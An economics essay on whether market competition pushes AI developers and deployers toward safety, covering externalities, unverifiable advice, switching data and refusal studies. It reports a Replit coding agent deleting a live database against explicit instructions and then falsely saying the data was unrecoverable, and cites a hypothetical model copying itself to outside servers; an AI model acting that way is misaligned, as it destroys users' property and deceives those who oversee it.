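# Which AI harms market competition corrects and which it does not

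## What makes a market punish a harmful product

Market discipline is the pressure customers put on a company because they can take their money elsewhere. A restaurant that makes its customers ill loses business, so its owner has a reason to keep the kitchen clean before any inspector visits. A market punishes a harmful product when people stop buying it, or pay less for it, and the maker earns less than it would have from a safer one. Whether the same pressure will make artificial intelligence safe is disputed, and the answer depends a good deal on the harm in question.

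Whether a market punishes a harmful product also depends on who is buying it. A developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains an AI model, and a deployer builds that model into a product or service. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) gives the example of an insurance company that offers its policyholders a chatbot running on an OpenAI model. The insurance company is the customer because it pays for the AI, and the policyholders who type the questions are the users. Someone with a personal chatbot subscription is both. The distinction matters when the customer and the user are different, because a market responds to whoever pays.

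Some of the optimists sell AI themselves. In WIRED's *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI* (December 2025), Anthropic's president compared the company's reports on its models' weaknesses to the crash-test studies a carmaker releases. "No one says, 'We want a less safe product,'" she said, and she described the market as partly self-regulating. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* credited the company's emphasis on safety with helping it win over big business. This is one magazine's interpretation of one firm's sales, and the buyers may have wanted good code at least as much as safety.

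In *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) make a stronger argument that doesn't require customers to think about safety. A developer that wants to beat its rivals at helping programmers needs a model that does what the programmer asked, so ordinary competition may produce more controllable AI as a by-product. They also ask regulators to specify the precise market failure they believe exists before acting on it. That is a fair demand, and meeting it requires examining each part of the market argument.

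### Six premises

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, set out the textbook conditions under which markets reward safety. Firms and consumers both have accurate information about how safe the product is, consumers prefer safer products and act on the preference, and the firm expects to be dealing with them for a long time. Spelled out for AI, the argument has six premises:

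1. The harm falls on the customer.
2. The customer notices the harm and traces it to the product.
3. The customer wants the harm gone.
4. The customer can move to a safer product.
5. The firm has enough to lose.
6. Rivals respond by being safer, and not merely faster.

When all six conditions hold, the case for leaving the harm to the market is strong, but each condition fails for some harms. A criminal who clones a voice and empties a pensioner's bank account hurts someone who never bought the voice software. A user who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot about a medicine may never find out that it was wrong. A user may enjoy hearing a chatbot praise a bad business plan. A company that has spent a year building its service around one model cannot replace it quickly, and its employees use whatever it has bought. A start-up with almost no assets may be judgment-proof, meaning that it could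 never pay for the damage it might cause and so has too little reason to prevent it. A developer losing customers to a competitor may respond by releasing its next model sooner, with less testing.

### Harm to people outside the bargain

An externality is a cost to third parties, who neither bought nor used the product, so it isn't part of the bargain between seller and customer. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a possible brake fault. Bad brakes endanger both the driver, who chose the car and can choose another make next time, and pedestrians, who had no part in the purchase. The carmaker has a commercial reason to protect the driver, and protects pedestrians mostly because the same brakes serve both.

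Many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, so companies may have too little incentive to reduce them, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence written with guidance from more than 100 experts. The report gives the example of sexual images of real people, made with AI without their consent. The psychological and social harm falls on the person depicted, not on the system's maker or user.

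How much less does a market care about outsiders? The cleanest measurement comes from British finance. Between 2001 and early 2011 the UK's financial regulators normally kept an investigation secret until it was over, then published the finding, the fine and any compensation in a single notice. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, used those notices to see how shareholders reacted when they learned everything at once. Out of 341 cases they kept 40 that involved listed companies and in which they could find no earlier leak and no other news that might muddy the result. For each firm they calculated an abnormal return, which is the part of a share-price movement that the wider market doesn't explain:

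abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α and β describe how the firm's shares had moved with the market over the previous 260 days. The paper subtracted the fine and the compensation from the resulting loss in the firm's value and treated the remainder as reputational loss, which was nearly nine times the fines.

The average differed sharply depending on whom the firm had wronged. In 26 cases it had wronged its own customers or investors, for instance by mis-selling financial products, and its shares fell by an average of 2.62% over the three days around the notice. In the other 14 it had wronged outsiders, for instance by neglecting its checks against money laundering, and its shares rose by an average of 0.24%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Fines and compensation differed between the two groups by only about a tenth of a percentage point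 of firm value, far too little to explain the gap.

Fourteen cases are not many, and most of the firms were banks or other financial companies, but studies of pollution found similar results. *Effects of harmful environmental events on reputations of firms* covered 73 incidents at power and oil companies between 1970 and 1992 and found no significant overall reaction in share prices. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, found that firms lose market value after a violation, but not detectably more than the legal penalties. The result held both in data from the 1980s and 1990s and in more recent cases. Armour and colleagues concluded in a VoxEU column that penalties should be much greater when the victims are third parties.

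None of these firms sold AI, so the evidence applies by analogy. I think the analogy is fairly good, because the mechanism has little to do with the industry. Customers whose own dealings with a firm went well have no reason to change the terms on which they trade with it. The main opposing force is employees' conscience. Askell and colleagues treat the purely profit-driven company as a worst case and point out that employees at technology firms have shown they care a great deal about what their products do to society. Such employees can push a company toward caution even when its customers do not.

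### Harm the customer cannot see

Economists sort goods by when buyers can judge their quality. Buyers can judge a shirt before they pay for it, but a haircut only afterwards. A credence good is one whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using it. The usual examples are medical treatment and car repair, where the expert who diagnoses the problem also sells the remedy. A customer whose car now runs still doesn't know whether it needed the new part.

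The output of a single AI model can fall anywhere on this scale. Code that crashes on its first run reveals the defect in seconds. Code with a security hole runs normally until an attacker finds the hole, and a taxpayer may never learn that a paragraph of tax advice was wrong. Detection also depends on the reader, since an accountant might quickly spot an error that the taxpayer would miss. People who rely on a language model as their primary source of expert knowledge are dealing with an expert whose expertise they cannot adequately evaluate, as *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) puts it.

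A seller has little to gain from improving what buyers cannot see. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reviews the economic models of product safety and reports that the less customers can see of a product's safety, the further the firm's care tends to fall below what is best for society. Askell and colleagues expect AI buyers to have trouble judging safety, since consumers cannot directly evaluate the safety of aviation software and a complex machine-learning model is no easier to inspect.

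Bengio and colleagues describe the harms that escape market pressure as diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace to their source, and say that private actors have fewer incentives to invest in safety against them. Each property makes a harm less likely to reduce sales, for a different reason. If a harm is diffuse, no single person loses enough to bother complaining, although the total may be large. If it is delayed, the customer may have renewed the subscription several times before the damage appears. A harm is hard to trace when several companies stand between the model and the person it hurt. A policyholder who gets a bad answer from an insurer's chatbot will probably blame the insurer, which may not know whether the developer's model or the insurer's own instructions caused the error.

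Researchers who count AI harms have the same difficulty. Hoffmann notes that the effects of overreliance on AI in education, or of AI companions on human relationships, rarely appear as individual incidents, so an incident database cannot easily capture them. A low count of such harms is therefore weak evidence that they are rare.

Reputation partly makes up for customers' missing information about safety. If one customer in a thousand discovers a flaw and publishes it, the other 999 can act on the news without being harmed themselves. Trout's review includes models in which a firm's reputation substitutes for this information and brings care closer to the efficient level. In the same models, however, reputation works less well as competition increases, whether through more firms or more similar products. This is probably because a firm in a crowded market earns little on each sale and has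 less future profit to protect. The conditions that make it easy for customers to leave also tend to reduce the profit a firm loses when they do, so more competition does not always mean more safety.

### Accidents and misuse

An accident is harm that nobody intended. Trout sorts accidents by whether the victim is a customer or a third party, and by whether the harm is small and frequent or large and rare. Large means more than $100 million. The examples in the table are Trout's.

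| | The victim is a customer | The victim is a third party |
|---|---|---|
| **Small and frequent** | A consumer follows faulty advice from an AI model and suffers a minor harm | A model reproduces someone else's copyrighted material |
| **Large and rare** | A company's AI coding agent, bought from another firm, puts a bug into a core technology platform and causes widespread shutdowns | A model still in testing copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes before its developer shuts it down |

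Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, argues that insurance could improve on markets and courts mostly for rare catastrophes that harm people who aren't customers. Markets do more to discourage harm when the victims are customers. In the simplest models, customers pay less for a product in proportion to the harm they expect from it, so an unsafe product earns less even if nobody sues.

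The table leaves out visibility. Faulty advice puts pressure on a developer only if the person who took it finds out that it was faulty. The line between customer and third party is also not always sharp. The company that bought the coding agent is a customer of the firm that made it, but the people who depend on the platform are not. Their losses affect the agent's maker only to the extent that they complain to the platform and the platform takes its business elsewhere. A large deployer with its own engineers may pass that pressure on effectively, but a small one may not know whom to blame.

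The table also leaves out misuse, which is harm that the user intended. Trout excludes it because nobody can buy insurance against their own deliberate attacks, and writes that "Insurers will never replace the police." Hoffmann distinguishes misuse, where only the user means harm, from "harm by design", where the developer built the system to do damage, as with some apps that turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. She classified a random sample of 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that depends on press reports. She linked 89 of them, the largest group, to failures of the AI itself. In another 48, it was unclear from the available information whether someone had misused an ordinary model or used one built to do harm. Journalists favor attention-grabbing stories, so these figures are a poor guide to how common each kind of harm is.

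Misuse poses a different problem for the market argument than invisible errors or injured bystanders do, because the customer benefits from the harm. A fraudster whose AI-written message persuades its target is a satisfied customer. A safeguard, meaning any measure that makes a model harder to misuse, makes the product worse for that customer, who will look for a competitor without one. Honest customers may still prefer to avoid a company with a bad reputation, but customers who misuse the product give companies a reason to leave safeguards out.

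### When a safeguard pays for itself

An example with invented numbers combines several of these conditions. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $10 million and prevents $30 million of harm, so society gains $20 million if the developer installs it. Suppose also that the developer loses one dollar in sales for every dollar of harm that customers trace to the product, and that no court or regulator steps in.

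If customers bear 80% of the harm, their share is $24 million. If they trace half of that to the product, the developer stands to lose $12 million, which is more than the safeguard costs, so the developer installs it. If customers bear only 10% of the harm, their share is $3 million. They again trace half of it, so the developer stands to lose only $1.5 million and doesn't install the safeguard, even though society would still gain $20 million from it.

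In general, with H for the harm prevented, C for the cost of the safeguard, s for the share of harm that falls on customers and t for the portion of that share they trace to the product, the developer acts when

s × t × H > C

whereas society benefits whenever H > C. With these figures, s × t has to exceed one third. Even a harm that falls entirely on customers goes uncorrected if they recognize only a quarter of it, because the developer then stands to lose $7.5 million and the safeguard still costs 10.

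A dollar of traced harm can cost the developer less or more than the dollar assumed here. If half of the customers who want to leave are tied to the product, the $12 million in the first case falls to $6 million and the safeguard no longer pays for itself. Bad publicity can increase the developer's loss by driving away customers who weren't harmed, but it would have to make that loss nearly seven times as large for the safeguard to pay for itself in the second case.

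Safety work also takes time. Fortune's *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (2026) reported on the commercial pressure that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says makes such work harder, and Askell and colleagues argue that competition can lead developers to invest less in caution than they otherwise would. Suppose that fitting the safeguard delays a release by three months, and a quicker rival takes $3 million of business in the meantime. The safeguard now costs the developer $13 million, while omitting it would cost $12 million, so the developer leaves it out. Society would still have been $20 million better off with the safeguard, apart from whatever customers lose by waiting, because the $3 million only moves from one company to another.

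## Errors that cost the customer money

Competition is most likely to correct mistakes that cost the paying customer money and come to light quickly. If a travel agency's chatbot quotes the wrong cancellation terms, the agency has to honor them or argue with an angry traveler. The agency pays for the AI and bears the loss, so it wants the errors to stop, and it knows which product failed. The open questions are how much safety the agency and its supplier will pay for and whether dissatisfied buyers actually leave their supplier.

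### One developer and several deployers

The travel agency is hypothetical. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, uses it to illustrate a mathematical model in which one developer sells access to several competing deployers. Events happen in this order:

1. The developer decides how much safety data to collect, meaning examples that train the AI model out of harmful or mistaken behavior.
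2. Each deployer bargains separately with the developer over its access fee.
3. Each deployer decides how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The deployers compete for consumers by deciding how much to sell.

Everyone maximizes profit and foresees the later steps. Accidents make each sale more expensive for the deployer, and safety data reduce that expense:

cost per unit sold = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

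Here a is what a unit would cost with a perfectly trained AI model, and b is the accident cost that data can remove. The deployer's own data are k and the developer's are n, where n = 1 stands for the safety already built in. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, shrinks the developer's contribution because general-purpose data suit a travel agency less well than its own customers' questions do. The formula follows the scaling laws of machine learning, which are observed patterns in how errors fall as training data grow.

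A deployer then collects

k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ), where k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| k* | Safety data the deployer collects itself | 10 minus the developer's contribution |
| k_m | Total safety data the deployer wants | 10 |
| n^ρ | The developer's data, so far as they are useful to the deployer | Varies |
| β | How fast accidents fall as data grow | 1 |
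| b | Accident cost per unit sold that data can remove | 0.1 |
| A | Profit the deployer loses for each rise of 1 in its cost per unit | 1,000 |
| λ | Price of one unit of safety data | 1 |

The deployer has a target amount of data, subtracts what the developer has already supplied and collects the rest. With the numbers in the table, the target is the square root of 1 × 0.1 × 1,000 / 1, which is 10 units. At that point, the remaining accidents cost the deployer 10 and the data costs 10, for a total of 20. Collecting only 5 units would raise the cost of accidents to 20 and the total to 25. Collecting 20 units would also raise the total to 25.

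If accidents become twice as expensive, so that b is 0.2, the target rises to about 14. It doesn't double, because each extra unit of data prevents fewer accidents than the one before.

### What competition among deployers adds

A deployer that cuts its accident costs can sell more, partly by taking sales from its rivals. Those sales are a gain for the deployer but not for the industry as a whole, so competing deployers spend more on safety than they would if they coordinated to maximize their joint profit.

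The size of the difference depends on the number of deployers, m, and the similarity of their products, γ, which runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The table below uses m = 4 and γ = 0.5. M is the number of consumers, and q is how much each consumer buys from each deployer. Market welfare is what consumers gain from their purchases plus everybody's profits.

| What the data should maximize | Formula for A | A | Safety data |
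|---|---|---|---|
| Each deployer's own profit | 2(2 + γ(m − 2))Mq / ((2 − γ)(2 + γ(m − 1))) | 1,000 | 10.0 |
| The whole industry's profit | 2Mq / (2 + γ(m − 1)) | 500 | 7.1 |
| Market welfare | (3 + γ(m − 1))Mq / (2 + γ(m − 1)) | 1,125 | 10.6 |

The deployers aim for about 41% more safety data than would maximize industry profit and about 6% less than would maximize market welfare. If their products were more alike, with γ at 0.8, they would aim for about 5% more than would maximize market welfare.

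The same formulas imply that adding competitors reduces safety. With eight deployers instead of four, each sells less and so has less to gain from lower accident costs. A falls to about 675, and the target falls from 10 to about 8.2.

### Why the developer may hold back

The developer's safety data help every deployer at once, which is a reason for it to do most of the collecting, but it doesn't receive the whole benefit. Suppose there are four deployers, ρ is 0.5 and a unit of data costs everyone 1. If the developer spends 3 to raise n from 1 to 4, its useful contribution to each deployer rises from 1 to 2. Each deployer can then collect one unit less, which saves the four of them 4 in total, so the developer and deployers together are better off by 1.

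But the developer recovers its money only through access fees. If it has the same bargaining power as the deployers and charges a flat subscription, it would recover half of the 4 and lose 1, so it collects nothing extra. Together, the deployers would gladly pay the shortfall, but each negotiates alone. Developers usually charge per token, a unit of text, which makes the developer even more reluctant.

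In this example the final product is no less safe, because the deployers make up the shortfall, but four companies pay separately for work that one could have done more cheaply. Safety suffers when deployers collect no data of their own and rely entirely on a developer that collects less than it could. Many real deployers probably do this. A dental practice with a booking assistant, for example, has nobody to collect safety data. Tsoy, however, assumes that all deployers are alike and can collect as much data as is profitable.

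### Audits, fines and subsidies

A minimum standard for deployers has no effect if it is below what they would choose anyway. In the example, a standard of 8 changes nothing and a standard of 12 raises the total from 10 to 12. An audit that requires the developer to do more may lead deployers to do less, but the total never falls. Weak regulation backfires in a simpler model, but not in Tsoy's. Overly strict rules, however, may lead deployers to decide against using AI or the developer to leave the market.

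Fines work by raising b, the cost of an accident, and subsidies by lowering λ, the price of data. Doubling b or halving λ raises the target to the same 14 units, but the deployer's costs differ. A deployer that has to supply all the data itself initially pays 20 for accidents and data together. It pays about 28 with the fine and about 14 with the subsidy, which costs the taxpayer about 7. The subsidy has to go to whoever is collecting the data. If deployers are collecting it, paying the developer does not change total safety, though it may reduce duplicated work.

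Shifting part of the deployers' existing accident costs to the developer changes only the fees, because the developer in turn charges the deployers for those costs. All of these results assume perfect enforcement.

The model leaves out catastrophes. It also assumes that accidents affect the deployer through lost reputation or penalties, so it doesn't count errors that nobody notices. The market-welfare figure omits the direct harm that accidents do to consumers, so the 6% shortfall could be too low. An extension in the appendix adds that harm, which usually raises the best level of safety, but not always. Safer deployers sell more, and if a large part of the harm can't be removed with any amount of data, more sales bring more of that harm.

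For the market argument, the most awkward omission in Tsoy's model is customers leaving for another developer. Tsoy sketches a version with several developers, in which competition lowers fees but does not change how much anyone invests in safety. The pressure on the developer comes from bargaining over what safety is worth, whereas ordinary accounts of market discipline rely much more on the threat to go elsewhere.

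### Does competition make products safer?

Economists debated this long before AI, and their textbook answer was that competition doesn't affect how safe a firm makes its product. *Market Structure, Liability, and Product Safety* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2016) explains why. A firm that chooses safety level x spends c(x) per unit on safety and leaves an expected harm of h(x) per unit. Customers who know the risk pay h(x) less, so the firm bears both costs and picks the x that minimizes c(x) + h(x). That choice doesn't depend on how many units the firm sells, so a $1 part that prevents $3 of expected harm in a toaster is worth fitting whether the maker is a monopolist or one of fifty competitors.

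The result depends on customers being able to observe x, and on safety being a cost per unit, like the toaster part. Much AI safety work is closer to research, which a developer pays for once, before it sells anything. *Markets, torts and social inefficiency* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2005) models safety as a fixed cost of this kind. In the model, adding firms always reduces safety effort, provided the products stay equally different from one another. Suppose, for example, that $1 million of research saves $1 in accident costs on every unit. A firm that sells 2 million units comes out $1 million ahead. If four firms sell 500,000 units each, the same research would cost any one of them $1 million and save it only $500,000. Trout lists such upfront costs among the reasons why leading AI developers may do too little safety research.

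Business stealing has the opposite effect. A firm with a safer product takes customers from its rivals, and it can take more of them when the products are more alike. As products become more similar, safety effort first falls and then rises. When products are very close substitutes, firms can even spend too much on safety, because a customer taken from a rival is worth a lot to the firm but little to society.

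Trout points out that copying weakens this incentive. A safety technique that competitors can adopt a month later wins few customers. Trout's review also found that reputation is less effective in crowded markets.

The deployers in Tsoy's model behave in the same way. More deployers means less safety data for each, and greater similarity between them first lowers and then raises that amount. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both models use nearly the same mathematics of competition. Whether AI developers face strong business stealing depends on how readily their customers substitute one AI model for another, and there are data on that.

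### Do customers switch?

OpenRouter is an online marketplace that gives software makers access to hundreds of AI models through a single connection. A buyer can change models by editing one line of code. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, collected daily usage figures for 249 models between January and April 2025 and studied three releases. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor fell and use of rival models hardly changed. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained users within weeks, with no obvious loss to competitors.

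Buyers were more loyal than the ease of switching would suggest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million tokens and scored 60.4% on a coding test, while Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%, yet Claude's users stayed. Fradkin offers several possible reasons, including qualities that the tests don't measure, the brand, and coding tools that work better with one model. The reason matters for safety, because customers who stay for a model's reliability in practice are rewarding that reliability, but those who stay because it fits their tools would find it hard to leave if it got worse.

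Fradkin also found that people using four popular apps drew on a mix of models, which economists call multi-homing, but an app's total can look mixed even if each user sticks to a favorite. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced that early study with a fuller one that added data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service and covered individual firms. In any given month, more than half the firms used one model. Most of those that used several still sent over 90% of their traffic to a single one, which the researchers interpret as experimentation. The share of firms using more than one model did double, from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025, so more of them have tried an alternative and know they could switch.

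Newer figures show much faster switching. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracks OpenRouter week by week from February 2024 to October 2026. The typical version of a leading AI model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and 96% within a year. Newer versions from rival developers took about four fifths of the lost share. The losses occurred within individual applications, so existing buyers were switching models.

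Customers have also switched models because of price. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that closed models, whose developers don't release the parameters, handled roughly 80% of OpenRouter's traffic in mid-2025. They cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models. By July 2026 the closed models of the four leading American developers handled 23% of the traffic. The two percentages cover slightly different groups of models, but the drop is too large for that difference to explain.

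So buyers on OpenRouter can and do leave, but it is unclear whether they leave because of errors. *State of AI* cites the heavy use of expensive models as evidence that customers will pay more for quality or trust (*State of AI*, 2026), but a purchase doesn't show which of the two the customer was paying for. Losing market share also doesn't always mean losing much revenue. OpenRouter's revenue grew about twelvefold over a typical version's first year, and Zhang and colleagues found that the median leading version still on sale at the end of that year earned only 8% less than at the start.

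OpenRouter also attracts the customers who care most about being able to switch. Its figures omit large companies with negotiated contracts, which have the most money to lose from a mistake and switch more slowly once they have tested and approved one model for their own systems.

### Three expensive mistakes

Three public cases from 2025 give an idea of who pays when an AI product fails a business. In April, the support bot of Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, told users about a nonexistent policy limiting each subscription to one device. Some subscribers said they were canceling, and co-founder Michael Truell apologized publicly and promised to label AI-written support replies.

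In July a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who had told it to change nothing. It then wrongly reported that the data could not be recovered. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically separate customers' test databases from their live ones.

In October the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund the Australian government part of a fee of about A$440,000. Deloitte had used an OpenAI model in preparing its report on the welfare system, and the report contained invented references. An academic who read the published report spotted them after the department that paid for it had missed them.

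In each of these three cases, the company that dealt with the customer paid for the error or changed its product, and nothing public suggests that the developer of the underlying AI model lost any business. This fits Tsoy's assumption that accident costs fall on deployers, but three well-publicized embarrassments are not a representative sample. They also don't show how much of the market pressure reaches the developer.

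### Waymo, Cruise and Uber

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, expect market forces to provide enough incentive to avoid accidents in many cases, with regulation filling the gaps. "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense," they write. Their main evidence is a comparison of four self-driving car companies. Alphabet's Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and leads the industry. General Motors' Cruise was more aggressive and was about to shut down when they wrote. Uber had a lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit. Tesla was aggressive too, and they left its fate open. They believe safety helped cause these outcomes, and they describe the role of regulation as "small but helpful".

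Regulators also played a large part in Cruise's decline. In October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which then dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its vehicles. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call the loss of the license a big part of the reason Cruise fell behind. General Motors ended its funding in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money the business would need.

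In Uber's worst accident, one of its self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The state's governor suspended Uber's testing there. Uber sold its self-driving unit in December 2020, when it was also trying to reduce heavy losses.

Both victims were third parties, so passengers had little reason to fear for themselves. In Cruise's case, the state took the cars off the road before anyone could learn whether customers would have stayed away. The comparison is therefore good evidence that unsafe companies can fail, but poor evidence that customers caused the failure. Four companies are also too few to separate the effect of safety from Waymo's other advantages, including an early start and a very rich parent company.

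Later events don't settle the question. In 2025 Uber began offering rides in Waymo's cars through its app in Austin and Atlanta, which suggests that the careful company ended up with the better product. Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin that June. In August a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a 2019 crash in which a car using its Autopilot system killed another bystander, a woman standing beside a parked vehicle.

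Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism about market forces depends on people being able to trace a harm to the product, a condition that matters for AI generally. After a crash, people can usually tell that the vehicle failed, and the company's reputation suffers at once. With social media, the link between product and harm is so hard to establish that researchers still dispute it, and market forces have arguably not been enough. A deleted database is more like a crash, because the customer can usually tell that the product caused the damage.

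### Market correction or technical progress?

If AI products make fewer costly mistakes than they did two years ago, pressure from customers may be part of the reason, but developers have also become better at building AI models in general. The cause matters because general progress may do little to fix an error that no one is paying to remove.

The switching data could fit either explanation. Zhang and colleagues can predict how fast a model loses share from the growth in rivals' capability and customers' sensitivity to it, without a separate measure of safety. But more capable AI models usually make fewer mistakes, so the capability score presumably reflects some aversion to errors. A better test would include each model's rate of costly errors and show whether, among models of equal capability and price, the one with fewer errors gains customers.

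Another test compares errors that customers check for with errors they don't. General progress in AI should reduce both, while customer pressure should mostly reduce the ones customers catch. The comparison is imperfect because mistakes that show up quickly are also easier to train against. The timing of a fix can also help separate the two causes. Replit announced its separation of databases within days of a public failure. General progress in AI can't explain that change, because it was a barrier in ordinary software that didn't require a more capable model.

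In programming, where bad code often fails in front of the buyer, a leading model version loses half its share of use in about nine weeks, while in translation its share doesn't decline. Older models may translate well enough, or buyers who can't read the target language may be unable to tell that a newer model translates better.

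## Errors that users do not notice

The market argument depends on customers noticing a harm and tracing it to the product. They can usually do both when a database is deleted, but many of the things people ask AI models for are hard to check, like a translation into a language they can't read.

### When an error comes to light

Users notice a crash immediately, but bad advice can go undetected for years. A customer whose will has too few witnesses may die before anyone notices the error. The tax office may contact a taxpayer who claims a deduction that doesn't exist, but nobody tells a taxpayer about a deduction they missed because a chatbot never mentioned it. A patient who follows bad advice about a rash will often recover anyway and may recommend the chatbot to a friend.

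This makes such advice a credence good, like car repair. Users need the knowledge they came for to check the answer, and even a bad outcome is weak evidence that the answer was wrong, because so much else affects it. But a dishonest mechanic knows that the part he replaced was fine, whereas a developer usually doesn't know which of today's answers are false. At best, it knows from testing roughly how many are. The customer's problem is therefore to tell a developer with a high error rate from one with a low rate.

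Missed errors make it harder to tell which of two AI models is more accurate. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that someone asks each model 200 questions a year, and one is wrong 10% of the time and the other 5%. A user who caught every error would count about 20 from the worse model and 10 from the better one, and the worse model would show more errors in about 96% of years. A user who caught one error in ten would count an average of 2 and 1. The worse model would then show more errors in only about 61% of years, the two would tie in about 21%, and the better model would look worse in the remaining 18%.

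The wording of an answer gives users little warning that it is wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that language models hedged in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, but unhedged answers were still wrong 40% of the time. Some questions left out a detail that the model needed, and only 27 of the 471 answers to these questions mentioned the gap or stated an assumption.

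### Would users rather hear "I don't know"?

A model that says it cannot answer, rather than giving a wrong answer, spares the user an error they would not have caught. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether users want this in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, a study of 599 adults in the United States. Each participant read 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance and watched each answer appear as if an AI system were typing it. The researchers had prepared the answers beforehand with OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some answers were true, some were hallucinations the researchers had requested, and some were refusals due to lack of knowledge rather than a harmful request.

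Participants rated their satisfaction with every answer from 1 to 5, and also rated the accuracy of every answer that wasn't a refusal. The five groups saw different mixtures:

| Group | People | True answers | Hallucinations | Refusals | Satisfaction with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 121 | 9 | 9 | 0 | – |
| Few, unexplained | 120 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1.23 |
| Few, explained | 120 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1.91 |
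| Frequent, unexplained | 120 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 1.24 |
| Frequent, explained | 118 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 1.41 |

In all four groups that saw refusals, people liked true answers best, hallucinations next and refusals least. They partly detected the errors, since they rated the hallucinations about 0.8 points less accurate than the true answers. Satisfaction was about three quarters of a point lower for hallucinations than for true answers, and nearly two points lower for refusals than for definite answers.

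Each explanation was a short statement that the system either couldn't find enough relevant information or had found conflicting information. The explanations raised satisfaction with refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 when refusals were rare. The rise was smaller when refusals were frequent, and could have been due to chance. Even when refusals were rare and explained, average satisfaction over the 18 answers was 3.21, slightly below the 3.38 in the group that saw no refusals.

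Participants also rated the definite answers of systems that sometimes refused no more accurate than those of the system that always answered. They were right, because the researchers rotated the refusals across questions without regard to what the models knew, and half of the definite answers were false in every group. The experiment doesn't rule out that a system whose refusals removed its worst answers could earn a better reputation over time.

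Participants in the study also had nothing at stake, since they received the same $2.94 whatever they believed. Someone asking about the dose of a heart medicine might much prefer a refusal to a guess. The invented errors may have been easier or harder to spot than natural ones. Most participants already used AI tools at least a few times a week, so inexperience probably doesn't explain their dislike of refusals.

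At the end, participants rated the system as a whole, including its trustworthiness and whether they intended to use such a system in future, and these ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. This is encouraging for supporters of market discipline, because a developer might be able to add honest refusals without losing many customers. The exception was people with a strong need for definite answers, who rated the system without refusals 0.41 points higher than the others. They were also worse at telling true answers from false ones.

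Refusing too often also makes a product less useful, and customers can reasonably leave because of it. Nahar and colleagues cite a test in which one version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had the lowest hallucination rate when it did answer, but refused nearly 57% of the questions that had an answer.

Dissatisfaction with an answer can matter even if no customer leaves, because developers train AI models partly on people's ratings of individual answers. If raters prefer a confident guess to an admission of ignorance, training will encourage guessing. The same ratings can teach a model sycophancy, which is flattery at the expense of the truth.

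### Why test scores encourage guessing

A customer who can't judge a model's answers can look up its score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 30% confident would score 0.3 points on average by guessing and zero by answering "I don't know", so guessing is always better for its score. If a wrong answer lost one point, the same guess would score 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, and "I don't know" would be the better answer.

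More generally, if p is the chance of being right and k is the number of points lost for a wrong answer,

expected score from guessing = p − k(1 − p)

If a correct answer earns one point, abstaining earns zero and a wrong answer loses k points, guessing raises the expected score only when the probability of being right, p, is greater than k / (1 + k). With no penalty, guessing is worthwhile whenever there is any chance of being right. With a penalty of one point, it is worthwhile only above 50% confidence, and with a penalty of three points, only above 75%. The right penalty depends on the use. Someone checking a drug interaction can tolerate less guessing than someone looking for birthday present ideas.

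Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this scoring is a main reason hallucinations persist. Some false statements arise earlier, when a model learns from a mass of text in which it can't tell certain facts from plausible inventions. Developers then tune the model to do well on tests, and the tests reward it for guessing when it is unsure. Figures that OpenAI published alongside the paper illustrate the effect on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

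| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score with no penalty | Score if each error costs a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 |

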